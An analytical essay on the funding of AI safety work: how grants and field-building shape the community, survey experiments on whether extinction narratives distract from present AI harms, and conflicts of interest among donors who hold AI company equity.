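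Dinerstein reports from the draft that many redirected scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended. Value for money looks better in the published paper, because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. Finding out whether an alignment grant changed a professor's direction would require looking at what they published a few years after the money ran out.

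### A field that trains its own applicants

The Future of Life Institute, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all try to bring people into AI safety, so current grants help determine who applies for later ones. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how this works at four sites: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

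They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step the student meets people who already agree about the main problem, some of whom will later evaluate grants.

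On this account, the frame and the money reinforce each other, so after a few years it may not be useful to ask which came first. A funder who fears catastrophe pays for a course, graduates propose projects on catastrophe, and the funder sees good proposals and concludes that the field is promising. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads Ahmed and colleagues as warning of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes rules for sharing and checking research so that outsiders can challenge the community's claims.

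Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the parallel community of AI ethics researchers in depth. Civil rights groups and the foundations that support them may well recruit and train people similarly, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. The study also didn't measure what would have happened to grants without the forums and prizes.

In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. If the frame had depended on his fortune, it should have faded too, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". Other donors remained, so the episode can't show that the community would survive without wealthy backers.

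The frame is also older than most AI fortunes. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces it to the organisation now called MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of very capable AI. In 2005 MIRI turned to the dangers instead. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. In that case, people who shared an interest in very capable AI helped to create AI wealth, whereas critics usually suggest that the wealth came first.

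Donors could still have chosen this frame from many. Campos and Schiff observe that the sector focuses much more on technical problems than social ones, and they attribute its rise to both its culture and its closeness to major donors. Those two influences are hard to separate in a case history. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott emphasize method more. They compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how people in the movement justify their giving. Someone who trusts ranking and measurement may be more comfortable with an alignment benchmark than with a dispute about who should own AI.

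### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

Public-accountability groups often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

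The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third.

One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing so many produces some false positives. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.051. The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The distraction effect could be small or depend on details of the question, but it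 isn't the strong, consistent effect that critics describe.

Participants in every group were more likely to think AI would cause immediate harms than existential ones. Philanthropic budgets don't match this pattern, since Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is much larger than Humanity AI's pledge. That gap would be hard to explain if public concern determined grants.

One reason for the difference is that a few people control most of these grants, and they needn't share the public's priorities. Another is that survey respondents can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, whereas a funder can't spend the same dollar twice. (Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes in their first two experiments, which does force a choice, but their main test uses separate ratings.)

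Even a change in budget shares may not show that one cause took money from another. Suppose a funder gives $90 million to alignment and $10 million to research on jobs. A new donor then adds $200 million for alignment. The share for jobs falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but no jobs researcher loses money. Jobs researchers would lose out only if the donor or the staff would otherwise have supported them.

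*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) places much the same limit on what the experiments show. It accepts them as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a foundation, distraction is most likely to affect how staff spend their time. A team that spends the summer starting alignment organisations can't spend that time learning labour economics, however concerned its members are about jobs.

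Newer studies focus on persuasion. Based on tests of messages with the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise people about AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works, but may also be attached to the strategy they recommend.

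Their finding makes grants harder to interpret. A funder who fears extinction might pay for videos about job losses because those attract more support, as the Future of Life Institute's programme on the "race-to-replace" suggests. Someone classifying grants could then file a campaign against superintelligence under distribution. The funder, rather than the applicant, would have relabelled the work.

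*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after the talk. People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical of the public. The survey measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much priority they would give it, so it can't show whether their concern about jobs fell.

### Donors with money in AI

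Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first announced funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. All three have funded AI safety work, so they could profit from a company whose dangers their grantees study.

Coefficient Giving's policy is to donate its equity investments in AI firms. This deals with the suspicion that someone will get richer by going easy on Anthropic. But the money available for grants still depends on AI valuations, because donated shares worth $500 million pay for twice as many grants as shares worth $250 million.

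That link will soon matter much more. Forbes has estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.8 percent of the company. If they all give away 80 percent of their holdings, as they have pledged, about a tenth of Anthropic will go to charity. At a $1 trillion valuation, that would be around $100 billion.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion since 2011 and is on track to give $2 billion this year. The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, but if 5 percent went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

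The Next Web concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That seems right about the amount of funding, which would shrink if AI shares crashed. The work would be less urgent if the crash came from stalled progress, but if it came from a serious accident, budgets would shrink just when governments most wanted outside experts.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a sharper worry about an AI company's employees becoming the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Even without a threat, a testing group whose donors mostly worked at Anthropic might soften a critical report because its director could guess how they would take it. Tax and matching rules could have a similar effect regardless of anyone's views. If an employer adds three dollars to each dollar its staff give to ordinary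 charities but does not match gifts to lobbying groups, a $100,000 gift is worth $400,000 to a research lab and $100,000 to a campaign for stricter laws.

Even the strongest version of the wealth explanation fails, because people with similar investments support opposing agendas. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and campaigns against regulating how they build models. Tallinn has also invested in an AI company, but he funds MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. AI wealth also funds research on taxes, wage insurance and basic income, not just work on existential risk.

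A more modest version, that donors avoid funding work that threatens their own holdings, is harder to dismiss. It is consistent with Anthropic's economic research agenda, which omits the market power of AI companies, and with the grants of Humanity AI's foundations, which get most of their money from older fortunes and fund groups that focus on that power. But several of those foundations were supporting civil rights and public accountability long before they took up AI, so their existing views would have led to the same grants.

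Coefficient Giving can fairly point out that it began funding AI safety when there was no Anthropic equity to protect. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has also offered funds for particular causes, open to any donor, since it changed its name in November 2025. More donors make it less dependent on Moskovitz, but if the new ones mostly hold Anthropic shares, its funding will depend more on the AI industry.

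The listings should provide better evidence, because employees will be able to sell their shares. If employees who sell all of them start giving to groups that want to break up or restrain AI companies, while colleagues who keep theirs don't, the wealth explanation will look much stronger. But those who sell may already have been more worried about AI, so a careful study would compare each person's giving before and after the sale.

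### The $3 billion map

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of nearly $3 billion in funding behind it. The total combines money already given with money funders are projected to give, so it can't serve as an annual budget or as a record of what the movement has spent. Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026 alone would make up a third of a sum that size, so the total depends heavily on whether projections are included.

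*Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Pirate Wires, puts funding from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion in 2025. This figure is easier to interpret because it covers a single year, but it doesn't measure AI safety funding either. Effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, put its own AI commitments that year at $351 million.

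Mapping who funds whom is still worthwhile. Someone who reads five alarming reports about AI should know if the same donor paid for all of them, since the reports may not be independent. The funders can reply that foundations normally support people who share their concerns, and that the Ford Foundation's funding of research on discrimination doesn't mean it made the problem up. A map of payments also looks the same whether the donor persuaded the grantees, the grantees persuaded the donor, or the same AI model alarmed both. Dates would help to tell these apart, especially when each organisation first took its position and when it received its first grant.
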